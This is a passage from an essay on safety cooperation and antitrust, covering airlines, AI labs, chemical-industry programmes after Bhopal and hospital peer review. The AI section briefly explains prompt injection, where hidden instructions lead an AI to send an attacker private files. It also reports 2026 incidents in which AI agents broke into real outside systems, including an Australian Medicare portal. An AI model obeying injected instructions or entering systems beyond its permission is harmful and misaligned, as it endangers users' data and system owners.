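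In interviews for Holmes Report's *Fear of Flying* (1989), airlines explained why they avoided advertising safety. They said that reassurance makes passengers wonder why they need it, and that an airline that boasts about safety and then has a crash looks worse than one that kept quiet. American Airlines preferred to advertise the skill of its pilots and mechanics and let customers infer that it was safe.

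### Why passengers do not pay for a safer airline

Fear of alarming customers is only part of the explanation. The economist Ian Savage starts from the theory that two competitors usually earn more if they offer different levels of quality, because they then compete less fiercely on price.

Suppose one airline charges $20 more than another on the same route, and its chance of a crash is lower by one in a million per flight. A passenger will be indifferent between them if avoiding a crash is worth $20 million, which is the difference in fare divided by the difference in risk. People who value avoiding a crash more than that will pay the extra $20, everyone else will take the cheaper flight, and both airlines can make a profit.

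Savage argues in *Competition on the Basis of Safety?* that this market fails mainly because passengers cannot see the difference in risk. Crashes are too rare to reveal it. In the FAA's *Aviation Safety Data Accessibility Study Index* (1997), consultants ranked eight major American airlines by a passenger's risk of death over three overlapping decades. A different airline ranked safest in each period, and each of the three ranked in the bottom half in the other two periods. Robert Crandall, the head of American Airlines, had said in 1991 that his company was ready to compete on safety if the FAA published figures for individual airlines. The consultants' results suggest that an airline's ranking on such figures would have depended mostly on luck.

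If passengers cannot recognise a safer airline, an airline has less reason to pay for extra safety. It could cut spending on maintenance and charge the same fares for years before anyone noticed. Savage cites a study of 35 American airlines between 1957 and 1986 in which a marked fall in profitability was associated with a 7.5 percent higher accident rate. The relationship was statistically weak and held only for small and medium-sized airlines. Savage thinks that passengers recognise and avoid a notoriously dangerous airline, which may help explain why the large airlines have not all reduced safety to the legal minimum.

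In *Gentlemen's Agreement*, William Voss (2010), then president of the Flight Safety Foundation, a non-profit that promotes safe flying, criticised the custom from inside the industry. He wrote that many leading airlines did far more than regulations required and risked losing business to cheaper competitors that did only the minimum. He wanted the industry to set higher standards publicly and name the companies that refused to follow them. Silence about safety makes airlines willing to share data, but it may also deprive the most careful ones of a reward.

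### Rankings and airlines known for their record

Some differences in safety are large enough for passengers to notice. Savage cites research that put the risk of death from 2000 to 2007 at about one in 14 million flights for airlines from rich countries such as Canada and Japan, and one in 800,000 for those from the poorest group of countries. When airlines from both groups fly the same route, safety can affect which one a passenger chooses. El Al has long attracted passengers with its reputation for security, but its American publicist told the Holmes Report that boasting about it would be like issuing a challenge. Instead, the airline relied on its guards and two-hour check-in to show passengers that it took security seriously.

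Independent rankings let an airline advertise its safety without making the claim itself. Airline Ratings monitors 320 airlines, and its *World's safest airline rankings for 2026* (2026) put Etihad first among full-service airlines, using criteria such as incident rates, fleet age and pilot training. Fewer than four points separated the first 14, and the publisher's chief executive called claims of significant differences among the top 25 "sensationalist and false". Etihad's government owner still publicised the result through the Abu Dhabi Media Office. In that announcement, Etihad's chief executive, Antonoaldo Neves, said he was proud of the award but added that airlines achieve safety by learning from one another, and he did not name any competitor as less safe.

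### Do rivals gain or lose after a crash?

After a crash, rival airlines may gain passengers, as they would in ordinary competition, or lose them because airlines share a reputation and the crash discourages people from flying at all.

*Market Incentives for Safe Commercial Airline Operation* (Borenstein and Zimmerman, 1988) compared American airlines' traffic after accidents with the traffic expected without them. It found little or no loss before the government deregulated fares in 1978 and only weak signs of one afterwards. Savage puts the loss at 10 to 15 percent of one month's demand, but notes that this may be an underestimate if airlines cut fares after a crash to keep their planes full. Airlines' shares also fell after accidents, but the losses were small compared with the harm to society. Moses and Savage, in *Aviation Deregulation and Safety*, give the average fall in stock market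 value as $4.5 million.

Mitchell and Maloney (1989), in *Crisis in the Cockpit?*, separated crashes that were the airline's fault from the rest and found that share prices fell significantly only when the airline was at fault. Part of the drop reflected higher insurance premiums. Manufacturers can lose more than airlines do. Chalk (1987), in *Market Forces and Commercial Aircraft Safety*, found that manufacturers lost an average of $21.3 million in value after fatal crashes that raised doubts about the aircraft's structure.

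The best evidence on how a crash affects rival airlines is *The Competitive Impact of Air Crashes* by Bosch, Eckard and Singal (1998), which compared rivals by how many routes they shared with the airline that had crashed. The more routes a rival had in common with that airline, the better its stock did, which suggests that some passengers switched to it. Rivals with little overlap tended to lose value, which suggests that some people stopped flying. In Taiwan, rivals lost more passengers who stopped flying than they gained from the airline that had crashed. Savage describes a study of crashes there between 1981 and 1999, after which the airline involved lost about 22 percent of its monthly traffic for two and a half months on average, while its competitors temporarily lost 5 percent.

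Kiwi International, a small American discount airline, experienced both effects within months. Its competitor ValuJet stopped flying in 1996 after a fatal crash. Aviation Week's *Kiwi International Air Lines has come under criticism for increasing fares* reports that Kiwi's bookings rose from 11,000 to 17,000. But the public began to distrust discount airlines, and Kiwi ran advertisements boasting of its "perfect safety record". The FAA then grounded four of Kiwi's aircraft after finding irregularities. Kiwi filed for bankruptcy protection on 30 September, and its president called the ValuJet crash a turning point in the airline's decline, according to O'Toole.

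Airlines therefore share a reputation only in part, and one can profit from a direct competitor's crash, though the gain may not last. The losses in these studies are also modest and short, so fear of other companies' accidents is unlikely to fully explain why airlines share data. The custom of silence about safety also helps explain it, because an airline will not lose customers over what it reveals.

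### Choosing silence and agreeing to it

Antitrust law allows each airline to decide independently not to talk about safety, and every airline has its own reasons to stay silent. The Supreme Court held in *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007) that a plaintiff cannot proceed merely by alleging that competitors behaved alike if each could sensibly have acted that way alone.

A promise among airlines not to advertise safety would be different, because it would limit competition over something passengers care about. A plaintiff's lawyer might cite Voss's phrase "gentlemen's agreement" as evidence of such a promise, but Voss appears to have meant a custom, and nothing suggests that airlines ever exchanged promises. If they had, a court would probably apply the rule of reason, as the Supreme Court required for the dental association's limits on advertising. The airlines could argue that comparisons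 between large carriers mislead passengers, and the unstable rankings would support that argument. But they would struggle to defend a ban on true and useful claims, such as one airline's statement that it had installed a warning system its competitors lacked.

Aboulafia's advice in Slate shows how easily a custom could become an agreement. He recommended that airlines adopt common health standards during the COVID-19 pandemic, and that any airline exceeding them do so quietly, without charging more or seeking market share. An airline can lawfully follow that advice on its own, but if all the airlines promised to follow it, their agreement would resemble the German car makers' promises not to outdo one another on cleaning exhaust.

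A safety pool can protect its members with a narrower rule that bars airlines from using each other's confidential reports in advertising but lets each airline advertise its own record. Without that protection, few would contribute reports.

### AI labs advertise safety

Labs market the kinds of safety that protect the buyer. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025, it told customers that the model was harder to trick with prompt injection than any other leading model. In a prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in a web page or email so that an AI system reading it will, for example, send the attacker private files. A company that lets an AI system read its email has good reason to pay for protection against this. Anthropic also said it suspected that the model was the best aligned of any developer's, meaning the most likely to behave as intended. By custom, airlines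 don't make similar claims about their pilots.

Labs also publish their rivals' weaknesses. In 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each tested the other's public models and published the results, a joint evaluation that *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations* (Felstead, 2026) gives as an example of what labs can do together. Anthropic reported that two of OpenAI's general-purpose models, GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, were more willing than its own models to help with simulated misuse. OpenAI reported that Anthropic's models refused up to 70 percent of the questions in one test of factual accuracy, while OpenAI's reasoning models answered more of them but made more mistakes. Both companies had agreed to the exercise, but a customer could still use the results to choose between them.

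Savage's analysis helps explain why labs behave differently from airlines. A passenger cannot test an airline's chance of crashing, but a bank can attack an AI model thousands of times before buying it and count how often it fails. Customers can therefore see and pay for resistance to prompt injection and a low rate of factual errors.

They have less reason to pay for protection that benefits other people. A bank gains nothing directly from a model that refuses to help make a biological weapon, and it may lose something if the same safeguard blocks a harmless medical question. It also cannot test whether a lab's future models might escape human control. Competition may therefore push labs to give these dangers less attention. Felstead quotes Jan Leike, who led OpenAI's alignment work before leaving in 2024, as saying that safety had "taken a back seat to shiny products".

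### When safety research improves the product

A report on a false terrain alarm does little to help one airline win passengers from another. Some AI safety research has much more commercial value. For example, the method of training a model on people's judgements of its answers came partly from research on making AI follow human intentions. In 2022 OpenAI reported that people preferred the answers of a model trained this way to those of GPT-3, which was more than a hundred times larger. The method made models less likely to produce harmful text and also much easier to use.

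A lab that finds a better defence against prompt injection can likewise offer customers an agent they can trust with more of their work. It may want to keep the method secret for the same reason an oil company guards a drilling technique. Felstead includes alignment methods among the things labs could usefully exchange and expects labs to keep competing on their other strengths. That is plausible for labs with different products, but the leader in a safety technique would have to give up an advantage it may be advertising.

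Labs could more easily share a description of a successful attack, because it warns other labs without revealing the defence. Even this harms the lab commercially if it reveals that a product on sale is vulnerable.

### Did the incidents of 2026 hurt every lab?

In June 2026 an OpenAI agent, an AI system that carries out tasks on its own, broke into a data portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The Australian government did not learn of the breach until September. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that the government responded by planning tougher treatment of AI. If the government goes ahead, labs not involved in the breach may have to follow the new rules too.

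Anthropic also had failures. Its *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which its models entered real outside systems during security tests. The models had been told they were in a simulation, but a mistake in the set-up had connected them to the internet. Meta and Google confirmed that their models had also entered real companies' systems during tests. If any of these labs had run an advertisement about OpenAI's breach, it would probably have invited questions about its own record.

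The effect on sales is much less clear. There seems to be no study of whether customers changed labs after these disclosures, and one would be difficult to do. Several labs reported incidents within a few months, and they release new models so often that a change in sales could have many causes, whereas the airline researchers had decades of crashes to compare.

The argument that AI labs share a reputation therefore rests mainly on politics. Voters and legislators may not distinguish one company's agent from another's, and a serious accident could lead to restrictions on every lab, as Three Mile Island did for nuclear power. The labs also build similar systems, so a failure at one is a reason to suspect the others.

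Frontier AI labs may gain from a rival's safety failures because customers know which model they are using and can often switch easily. A lab whose rival leaks a client's files may win that client, much as Kiwi at first won ValuJet's passengers. A lab that has built its brand on caution may also benefit when a less careful one fails, unless the failure is bad enough to frighten customers away from AI altogether.

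Both arguments can be right, because they apply to different accidents. A small failure that harms a lab's own customers probably helps its competitors, while a catastrophe that harms the public would probably hurt every lab. But small failures are far more common and would supply most of the reports in a safety pool, so each lab would often have to tell its competitors about faults that could help them win its customers.

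Because labs compete on safety, telling one another which safeguards their next models will include would carry more antitrust risk than reporting past attacks. It would be even worse if labs imitated the airlines by promising not to advertise safety, because that would remove one of the few commercial rewards for making a model safer. Brookings' *With AI, we need both competition and safety* (2024) instead recommends a market that rewards companies for exceeding a common safety standard.

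## What kept chemical companies' cooperation lawful after Bhopal?

Chemical companies compete on price, often with identical products. They also compete on production methods, so a company that can make a chemical more cheaply has good reason to keep its method secret. The industry has a record of price fixing. In 2013 a jury found that Dow Chemical had conspired with rivals to fix the prices of chemicals used in polyurethane foam, and Dow paid $835 million in 2016 to settle the case.

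Dow and its competitors have worked together on accident prevention since 1985 through the Center for Chemical Process Safety (CCPS), which has no antitrust immunity. CCPS deals with technical subjects, belongs to an engineering society and requires little of its members. The trade association's programme, Responsible Care, required more, which made it harder for the association to discipline careless members without organising a boycott.

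### An engineering society as host

On 3 December 1984, water contaminated a tank of methyl isocyanate at a Union Carbide pesticide plant in Bhopal, India. The toxic gas that escaped killed more than 3,000 people and injured over 100,000, according to CCPS (2025). In February 1985 industry leaders asked the American Institute of Chemical Engineers to lead a joint effort to prevent such disasters, and the institute set up CCPS the next month.

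The institute is a professional society for engineers, not an association that represents chemical companies. *Changing Business as Usual*, a chapter of the report by the commission on the Deepwater Horizon oil spill, later described the drawback of relying on a trade association instead. Industry officials told the commission that the oil companies' trade association, which also lobbies, increasingly wrote safety standards that almost any operator could already meet.

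Companies still choose much of CCPS's work. CCPS's *2015 Annual Report* shows that each member company had a seat on the committee that selected projects, while the institute's officers and directors and the head of CCPS made up the board responsible for the finances. An Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) official sat on a separate advisory board with managers from Dow, BP, ExxonMobil and other companies.

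The membership of CCPS also extends well beyond chemical manufacturers. By the end of 2025 CCPS had about 300 member companies in 49 countries, including consultancies that sell safety advice, and its regional meetings drew people from food, steel, mining and oil companies. Some members buy what others sell, which makes CCPS a poor place to fix prices, though two competitors could still talk privately after a meeting.

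CCPS mainly writes guidelines on general methods, such as how to look for hazards in a new process or maintain old equipment. It also publishes the *Process Safety Beacon*, a monthly page that describes a real accident and how to prevent similar ones. CCPS estimates that the *Beacon* reaches a million readers, in more than 40 languages, and companies can receive it without joining. A company outside CCPS therefore still gets many of the lessons and would struggle to argue that its competitors had shut it out.

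### The incident database

CCPS members can also pool reports of their own accidents and near misses in the Process Safety Incident Database. Each participant signs an agreement with CCPS that sets the database's rules.

Suppose one of the four chlorine makers wants to submit its report on the failed gasket. It can join because it is a manufacturer, but it must pay an annual fee based partly on its size and contribute a minimum number of incidents. Some fields in the report are compulsory and others optional, so the company can leave out some details of its process. CCPS must keep the source anonymous, and the agreement states that without strict confidentiality the project "could not exist". This promise is only contractual, so a court could still order the company to produce its own copy, as with INPO's reports.

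The other participants can search the reports and receive regular summaries. They may use the material within their own company and any company they control, but may not share it with anyone else. This rule covers only the pooled data, so the chlorine maker can still tell its customers about its own gasket. Each participant may have one representative on the committee that manages the database with CCPS, and someone at every meeting must act as antitrust monitor.

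If a participant breaks the rules, CCPS can cancel its agreement by written notice. The company then loses access to the database, but it can keep selling chlorine and buying insurance. Cancellation is therefore a much weaker punishment than suspension from INPO would be for a nuclear operator, and much less likely to count as a boycott.

The database is small. In 2023 it held over 870 incidents and had users from over 125 companies (CCPS, 2023). CCPS had 258 members at the time. By the end of 2025 the database held over 875 incidents. The figures are rounded, but they suggest that companies added very few reports in two years. By 2007 nuclear plants were sending INPO more than twice as many reports every year as the database holds in total.

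One likely reason is that companies gain more from reading others' reports than from writing their own. The organisers foresaw the problem, since the agreement lets CCPS close the database if too few reports arrive. Companies may also worry that a report could help someone suing them after an accident.

The slow growth lowers the antitrust risk. Most of the reports must be at least two years old, and a competitor can't use an old gasket failure to predict next month's supply of chlorine. But the slow growth also means a company with a new kind of failure is unlikely to find a recent example.

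### Responsible Care

The Chemical Manufacturers Association, now called the American Chemistry Council, followed the example of Canadian companies and adopted Responsible Care at the end of the 1980s to repair the industry's shared reputation. *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) reports that the proportion of Americans with a favourable opinion of the industry fell from 30 percent in 1980 to 14 percent in 1990. Only people living within a few miles of a plant distinguished one company from another.

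Every member of the association had to adopt six codes, which together contained more than 100 practices. The codes covered emergency planning with local communities, pollution, process safety, workers' health, the transport of chemicals, and their use by customers. They required companies to manage these areas but did not specify results. The pollution code, for example, called for continuing reductions in waste without giving an amount. King and Lenox note that a company could have met this requirement by using less paper in its offices.

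Such loose codes are weak safety rules, but they avoid the German car makers' antitrust problem. Each company set its own targets, so it could still try to outdo its competitors.

The association was slow to check what its members did. According to Nash's *Industry Codes of Practice*, members at first graded themselves, and only a consultant saw the individual results. In 1996 the association's board began giving one of its committees the names of companies that had fallen behind, and committee members urged those companies to do more. In 2000 the board decided to rank all 191 members on parts of the codes and send them the list. The association could expel a company but maintained that it never had, although some reportedly resigned under pressure. One board member described the approach as gentle, with no force behind it.

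A public interest group tested Responsible Care in 1998 by asking members' plants for information the programme required them to share. Only 25 percent were willing and able to provide it, according to *Third Party Certification and Self-Regulation* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic, 2014).

### Did members pollute less or have fewer accidents?

King and Lenox studied the toxic emissions that 3,606 chemical plants reported to the EPA between 1987 and 1996. They weighted each chemical by its toxicity, then compared each plant's total with what they would expect for its size and line of business. Companies with dirtier plants were more likely to belong to the Responsible Care programme, and members improved more slowly than non-members.

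The difference in improvement was no longer statistically significant when King and Lenox controlled for lasting differences between companies. That test was weak because few companies joined or left during the period. The safest reading is that membership produced no visible improvement in emissions. King and Lenox concluded that, without penalties, some companies were using membership to look responsible while doing little.

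A more charitable explanation is that companies with unusually difficult plants may have joined because they wanted help, so they would have looked bad even if the programme was working. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013), in *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?*, tried to rule this out with data on 3,278 plants from 1988 to 2001. They looked for reasons for a company to join that were unrelated to the plant they were measuring. An earlier draft, *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, gives the example of a Dow plant in New Jersey under local pressure to clean up. The pressure makes Dow as a whole more likely to join but does not directly change what a Dow plant in Louisiana emits.

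By this method, membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9 percent, at a time when the average plant was cutting its pollution by 4 percent a year. The exact figure is uncertain. The method fails if Dow applies in Louisiana what it learned in New Jersey, although the researchers ran statistical tests for this. Neither their draft nor the published version found that the programme reduced pollution. The draft, which covered fewer plants, found no average change in pollution relative to a plant's size, whereas the published version found an increase of 15.1 percent.

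The same two researchers found the opposite for accidents. *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents* (Finger and Gamper-Rabindran, 2013) covers 2,963 plants over the same years. According to their presentation of the research, they counted accidents that killed at least one person or put three in hospital. They estimated that membership of Responsible Care reduced these by 2.99 a year for every 100 plants, or 69.3 percent. When they matched members' plants with similar plants outside the programme, the estimated reduction was only 0.66.

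Companies had a stronger reason of their own to prevent accidents than to cut routine emissions, because an explosion wrecks the owner's plant and stops its production, while routine emissions mostly harm the neighbours. A company that learns how to prevent an explosion will often act on the lesson without any threat of punishment. CCPS may also deserve some of the credit, since many large companies took part in both programmes.

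### Certification by outsiders

The association approved compulsory certification by outside auditors in June 2002. That autumn, Terry Yosie of the American Chemistry Council answered Lenox's criticisms by pointing to changes already under way, according to Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002). The association had replaced the old codes with a new management system and added a security programme with outside verification. Members had to start obtaining the wider certification in 2005, finish by the end of 2007 and renew it every three years. King writes in Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?* that, according to a federal report, his research with Lenox helped the programme improve.

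Later research found little sign that certification reduced accidents or emissions. Li, Khanna and Vidovic, in *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents*, compared members' plants with other plants before and after 2005, using data on 1,136 plants from 1996 to 2010, and found no statistically significant effect on accidents. Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna (2019), in *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs*, made the same comparison for emissions from 821 plants and found no discernible effect.

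Outside audits did not make up for the lack of strong enforcement, and one reason may be that certification came too late to show a benefit. Li and colleagues found in their 2014 draft that between 1995 and 2010 members no longer had significantly fewer accidents than other companies, perhaps because the others had caught up. Auditors also certify management systems, and a company can have good procedures on paper without cutting its emissions.

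The oil spill commission viewed Responsible Care more favourably. It reported an analysis that attributed the programme's success less to the power to expel members than to executives from leading companies, who pressed others to comply at industry meetings. That pressure may help explain the fall in accidents, but it did not produce cleaner plants.

### When does punishing a careless company become a boycott?

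King and Lenox cite antitrust law as one reason the association had so little control over its members. This is plausible, because competitors who jointly punish a company can be accused of trying to weaken it. But chemical distributors, which buy chemicals from manufacturers and resell them, worked under the same law and were much stricter.

The chemical distributors' trade association adopted its own code in 1991. In 1995 it expelled three companies that refused to take part in an outside review of their environmental policies. After voting in 1998 to require on-site inspections, it expelled nine more for refusing them. Nash attributes the difference to commercial incentives. Trade associations depend on members' fees, and a manufacturer that disliked the rules could leave. Distributors had more reason to accept strict rules, because the manufacturers that supplied them wanted proof that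 they handled chemicals safely.

Expelling a company for refusing an inspection carries a fairly low antitrust risk if the company can do business without being a member. Courts would probably apply the rule of reason, as the Supreme Court did to the office-supply cooperative. The distributors' association also kept secret the names of the companies it expelled, which limited the damage to their business but made expulsion less of a deterrent.

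The risk grows when the market starts to rely on membership. If every large manufacturer sold only to members, an expelled distributor would have little left to sell. That would make expulsion an effective punishment and give the distributor a much stronger boycott claim.

Suppose a customer of the four chlorine makers stores its chlorine in a corroded tank. Any one of the makers is free to stop deliveries on its own until the customer replaces the tank, but the customer might then buy from another maker, so the refusal may not make anyone safer. If all four agree to stop deliveries, the customer has to replace the tank or do without chlorine. The agreement would protect the neighbours, but it would resemble the gas utilities' refusal to supply Radiant Burners' customers. Under the engineers' case, the companies could not defend it by arguing that it might save lives.

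By about 2000, a group of 18 chemical manufacturers was paying for inspections of distributors that handled especially hazardous chemicals. Inspectors recorded how workers did their jobs, such as unloading a truck, as well as whether the distributor had a written procedure. A manufacturer could read the report before starting or renewing a contract.

A 1925 Supreme Court decision supports this kind of exchange. Cement makers had told one another which customers were behind on their payments, and the Court found this lawful because the companies had not agreed on how to treat those customers. By the same reasoning, the 18 manufacturers could share an inspection report if each decided for itself how to treat the distributor. A joint promise to drop every distributor that failed would be far riskier legally.

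The distributors' code came closer to such a promise by requiring members to "cease doing business with customers whose practices are inconsistent" with the code. Each distributor judged its own customers, which is legally safer than using a common blacklist, but all of them had accepted the same duty to stop dealing with those that fell short. An excluded customer could argue that this was an agreement not to deal with it. The distributors would have a stronger defense if they applied published criteria, used inspectors with no stake in the result and let the customer correct the fault.

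### What the safety regulations contributed

A government agency can punish a careless company without organising a boycott. King and Lenox suggest that INPO succeeded partly because nuclear operators knew the Nuclear Regulatory Commission could act against a company that ignored its peers. They recommend leaving punishment to well-informed outsiders, such as a regulator or independent certifiers.

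After Bhopal, regulators gained more specific powers over the chemical industry. In 1992 the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), which protects workers, issued a process safety rule for plants that hold large amounts of dangerous chemicals. Companies must study the hazards of each process, maintain their equipment, and investigate any incident that caused or could have caused a catastrophic release. The EPA followed in 1996 with a risk management rule to protect people outside the plant. Companies it covers must work out what a worst-case release would do and file a plan with the agency.

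The EPA's rule has changed with each recent administration. In 2024 the agency required some companies to hire outside auditors after an accident and to consider safer technologies. In March 2025, under President Trump, it said it would reconsider those requirements.

These regulations cannot be what first made the companies' cooperation lawful, because CCPS is seven years older than OSHA's rule. They also require each company to investigate its own incidents but do not authorise competitors to exchange the results. The EPA official on CCPS's advisory board could not exempt CCPS's members from the Sherman Act either.

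But the regulations did make lawful pooling easier. A company that has investigated a near miss for OSHA already has most of what it needs for a report to the database. Because the law requires rival companies to look for hazards, their engineers also have an obvious reason to compare methods. And because OSHA can fine a company that neglects its equipment, CCPS does not have to punish companies itself.

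OSHA's rule also gave CCPS's guidelines more weight. It requires companies to show that their equipment follows "recognized and generally accepted good engineering practices", and a CCPS guideline can help establish what those are. If a guideline advised against a type of valve, the valve's manufacturer could lose sales even though nobody had to follow the guideline. Consultancies on CCPS's drafting committees may also have an interest in what the guidelines say, since some sell the kind of analysis that a guideline might recommend.

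Being part of an engineering society would not protect CCPS in such a dispute, just as being one did not protect ASME against Hydrolevel. CCPS has stronger protection because its database shares anonymous accounts of past accidents, and each company still decides what to buy, whom to supply and how much to spend on safety.

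## Why did hospital peer review need an act of Congress?

Doctors who review a colleague's work often compete with that colleague for patients, and an unfavorable review can end the colleague's practice. In the 1980s a surgeon in Oregon convinced a jury that rival doctors had used peer review to get rid of him, and the court tripled his damages to almost $2 million. Fear of such suits led Congress to give reviewers partial antitrust immunity, which INPO, CAST and CCPS have never had.

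### The surgeon in Astoria

Astoria, a city of about 10,000 people, had one hospital. Most of the doctors on its staff were employees or partners of a private group practice, the Astoria Clinic. Timothy Patrick, a general and vascular surgeon, joined the clinic in 1972. A year later the partners offered him a partnership, but he declined and opened a competing practice of his own.

According to the U.S. Supreme Court, the clinic's doctors then sent him almost no patients, even when the clinic had no general surgeon of its own, and referred people to surgeons as far as 50 miles away. They often refused to advise him on cases or cover for him when he was unavailable, then criticised him for not arranging advice and cover.

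In 1979 Gary Boelling, a partner in the clinic, complained that Patrick had left a patient with a newly hired associate, who then left the patient unattended. The hospital's medical staff referred this and other cases to the state Board of Medical Examiners, which licenses doctors. Another partner, Franklin Russell, chaired the committee that investigated the cases and drafted the board's letter of reprimand. The board withdrew the letter after Patrick challenged it in court.

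Two years later a surgeon from the clinic asked the hospital to review Patrick's privileges (his permission to treat patients there). A staff committee recommended ending them. Patrick demanded a hearing and got a panel of five, chaired by Boelling. He asked the members to testify about any bias against him, but they refused. He resigned before the panel reached a decision.

By then he had sued the clinic's partners under the Sherman Act. The judge told the jurors to find for Patrick only if the doctors had specifically intended to injure or destroy competition. The jury awarded him $650,000, which the judge tripled to $1.95 million.

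At the U.S. Supreme Court oral argument in *Patrick v. Burget* (1988), the two sides disagreed about Patrick's ability as a surgeon. The doctors' lawyer said Patrick had excellent hands but poor judgement, and had attempted difficult operations in a hospital without a pathologist. Patrick's lawyer said witnesses had called Patrick the better surgeon in town. He also said that Patrick had offered to accept a neutral panel's verdict, but that the hospital had refused to appoint one. Outside reviewers could have decided whether Patrick was dangerous without having a stake in the answer.

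The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, overturned the verdict in 1986. It found substantial evidence that the doctors had acted in bad faith and called their conduct "shabby, unprincipled and unprofessional". But it held that they had state action immunity, because Oregon required hospitals to carry out peer review and, in the court's view, supervised it.

### Why Oregon's supervision fell short

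State action immunity comes from a 1943 Supreme Court case about a California programme that restricted competition among raisin growers and kept prices up. LSU Law Center's *State Action Immunity* explains that the growers would have broken the law if they had made the same arrangement themselves. The Court held that the Sherman Act does not stop a state from replacing competition with its own rules. Later decisions extended the immunity to private parties who carry out a state's policy.

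Under a test the Court set out in 1980, private parties qualify only if the state has clearly expressed a policy of restricting competition in the way they did and actively supervises their conduct. Courts require supervision because private parties who restrict competition may be serving their own interests instead of the state's.

In May 1988 the Supreme Court ruled for Patrick without dissent. Justice Marshall's opinion addressed only supervision, because failing either requirement defeated the immunity. He wrote that state officials must have and use the power to review particular decisions and reject those that conflict with state policy.

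No one in Oregon had supervised hospitals' peer review decisions in this way. The state's Health Division could punish a hospital that had no peer review procedure, but it could not reverse a decision about a particular doctor. Hospitals had to tell the Board of Medical Examiners when they ended a doctor's privileges, but the board could act only on the doctor's licence. Oregon's courts had never settled whether they could review such decisions, and had indicated that any review would check only whether the procedure was reasonable and some evidence supported the result.

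By this standard, a safety pool that expelled a company would have immunity only if a state official examined the expulsion and could overturn it. Inviting an official to the pool's meetings or having the state approve its rules would not be enough. Calling the pool a state board might not be enough either. North Carolina's dental board, which practising dentists controlled, had been telling non-dentists to stop selling teeth whitening. In 2015 the Supreme Court held that the board also needed active state supervision to have immunity.

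The Astoria doctors had also argued that the threat of antitrust suits would discourage doctors from serving on review committees. Marshall replied that they should take this argument to Congress, which had already acted on it. In August 1988 the Ninth Circuit sent *Patrick v. Burget* back to the trial court.

### The four conditions in the 1986 Act

Congress passed the Health Care Quality Improvement Act in November 1986, after the verdict for Patrick and before the Supreme Court's ruling. The Act did not apply to earlier events, so it could not help the Astoria doctors. The opening findings of the U.S. Code's *Health Care Quality Improvement Act of 1986* (1986) state that the threat of triple damages "unreasonably discourages" doctors from taking part in peer review. Congress also wanted to stop incompetent doctors from moving to states where nobody knew their record.

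The Act protects decisions that affect a doctor's privileges and are based on the doctor's competence or conduct, provided that the reviewers met four conditions:

1. They reasonably believed that they were acting to further good care.
2. They made a reasonable effort to find out the facts.
3. They gave the doctor adequate notice and a hearing, or another procedure that was fair in the circumstances.
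4. They reasonably believed that the facts they had found justified the action.

Courts presume that the reviewers met all four conditions, so a doctor who wants damages must show that they probably failed to meet at least one. This is a considerable advantage for the reviewers, because a defendant who claims an exemption usually has to prove it.

A hospital can be sure of meeting the third condition by following the model procedure in Title 42 of the U.S. Code. The doctor must get at least 30 days' notice of the hearing and the right to have a lawyer and question witnesses. Either an arbitrator whom both sides accept or people appointed by the hospital may decide the case, but the hospital's appointees can't be in direct economic competition with the doctor. A panel chaired by a partner in the rival clinic would probably not have qualified. The model is optional, however, and a hospital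 may suspend a doctor immediately and hold the hearing later if waiting could endanger a patient.

Reviewers who meet the conditions owe no damages under federal or state law, except for civil rights violations. People who give them information are also protected, unless they know it is false. The Justice Department and state attorneys general can still sue, and the doctor can still ask a court for an injunction, such as an order to restore privileges. A doctor who loses a frivolous lawsuit may have to pay the reviewers' legal costs.

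The Act does not protect a decision based mainly on a doctor's fees, advertising or other efforts to win patients. It also does not cover reviews of nurses, or a professional society that a court or the FTC has found, within the past five years, to have used anticompetitive means to restrict practitioners. Congress applied the immunity to claims under state law from October 1989, but let states adopt it sooner. Oregon did so in 1987 (Or. Rev. Stat. § 441.089).

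### The duty to report

In exchange for immunity, a hospital that restricts a doctor's privileges for more than 30 days must report it to the state medical board, which passes the report to the federal government. Insurers must report what they pay to settle malpractice claims. The government keeps these reports in the National Practitioner Data Bank, which opened in 1990. Every hospital must check the data bank when a doctor applies to join the staff and every two years after that. A hospital that substantially fails to report can lose its immunity for three years.

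The 1986 Act also requires a hospital to report a doctor who gives up privileges while under investigation. At the oral argument in Patrick's case, a justice asked why the hospital had closed its file when Patrick resigned if it thought he was incompetent. Under the Act, the hospital would have had to report his resignation.

The Data Bank is useful to hospitals only because its reports name the doctor, whereas ASIAS removes names before analysts study the records. The Act keeps the Data Bank's reports from the public but lets anyone request data with no identifying details.

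A report makes an unfair review much more damaging, because every hospital where the doctor later applies will see the report. Hospitals may also be reluctant to impose a punishment they must report. The consumer group Public Citizen found that almost half of American hospitals had never reported a doctor by the end of 2007. Some were small and may have had nobody to report, but the figure suggests that immunity from damages did not remove all of hospitals' reasons to avoid disciplining doctors.

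### Two doctors who lost

The Ninth Circuit's *Austin v. McNamara* (1992) was the first case to apply the immunity, according to Kadzielski, a healthcare lawyer. George Austin was one of five neurosurgeons in Santa Barbara, California. He said that the other four attacked his judgement at meetings and that some refused to cover for him.

In 1986 one of these competitors became the hospital's chief of surgery, reviewed Austin's 30 cases from the previous year, and found fault with 26. Two outside neurosurgeons gave Austin a generally favourable report but advised the hospital to keep monitoring him. The other local neurosurgeons then helped review more of his cases. The hospital suspended him on 17 November 1986, three days after the Act took effect.

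Austin appealed to a panel of impartial doctors and a former appeals judge. The panel found the suspension unreasonable and reinstated him after about seven months, but it also found that he had given one patient substandard care, and it placed conditions on his work. Austin sued for antitrust damages, and the trial judge rejected the claim without a trial.

The Ninth Circuit agreed by two votes to one. It held that the other neurosurgeons' hostility was irrelevant, because the test under the Act is whether reviewers with the same information could reasonably have believed the suspension was justified. The impartial panel had overturned the suspension, but it had also criticised Austin, so the majority thought no jury could find that the hospital lacked a reasonable belief.

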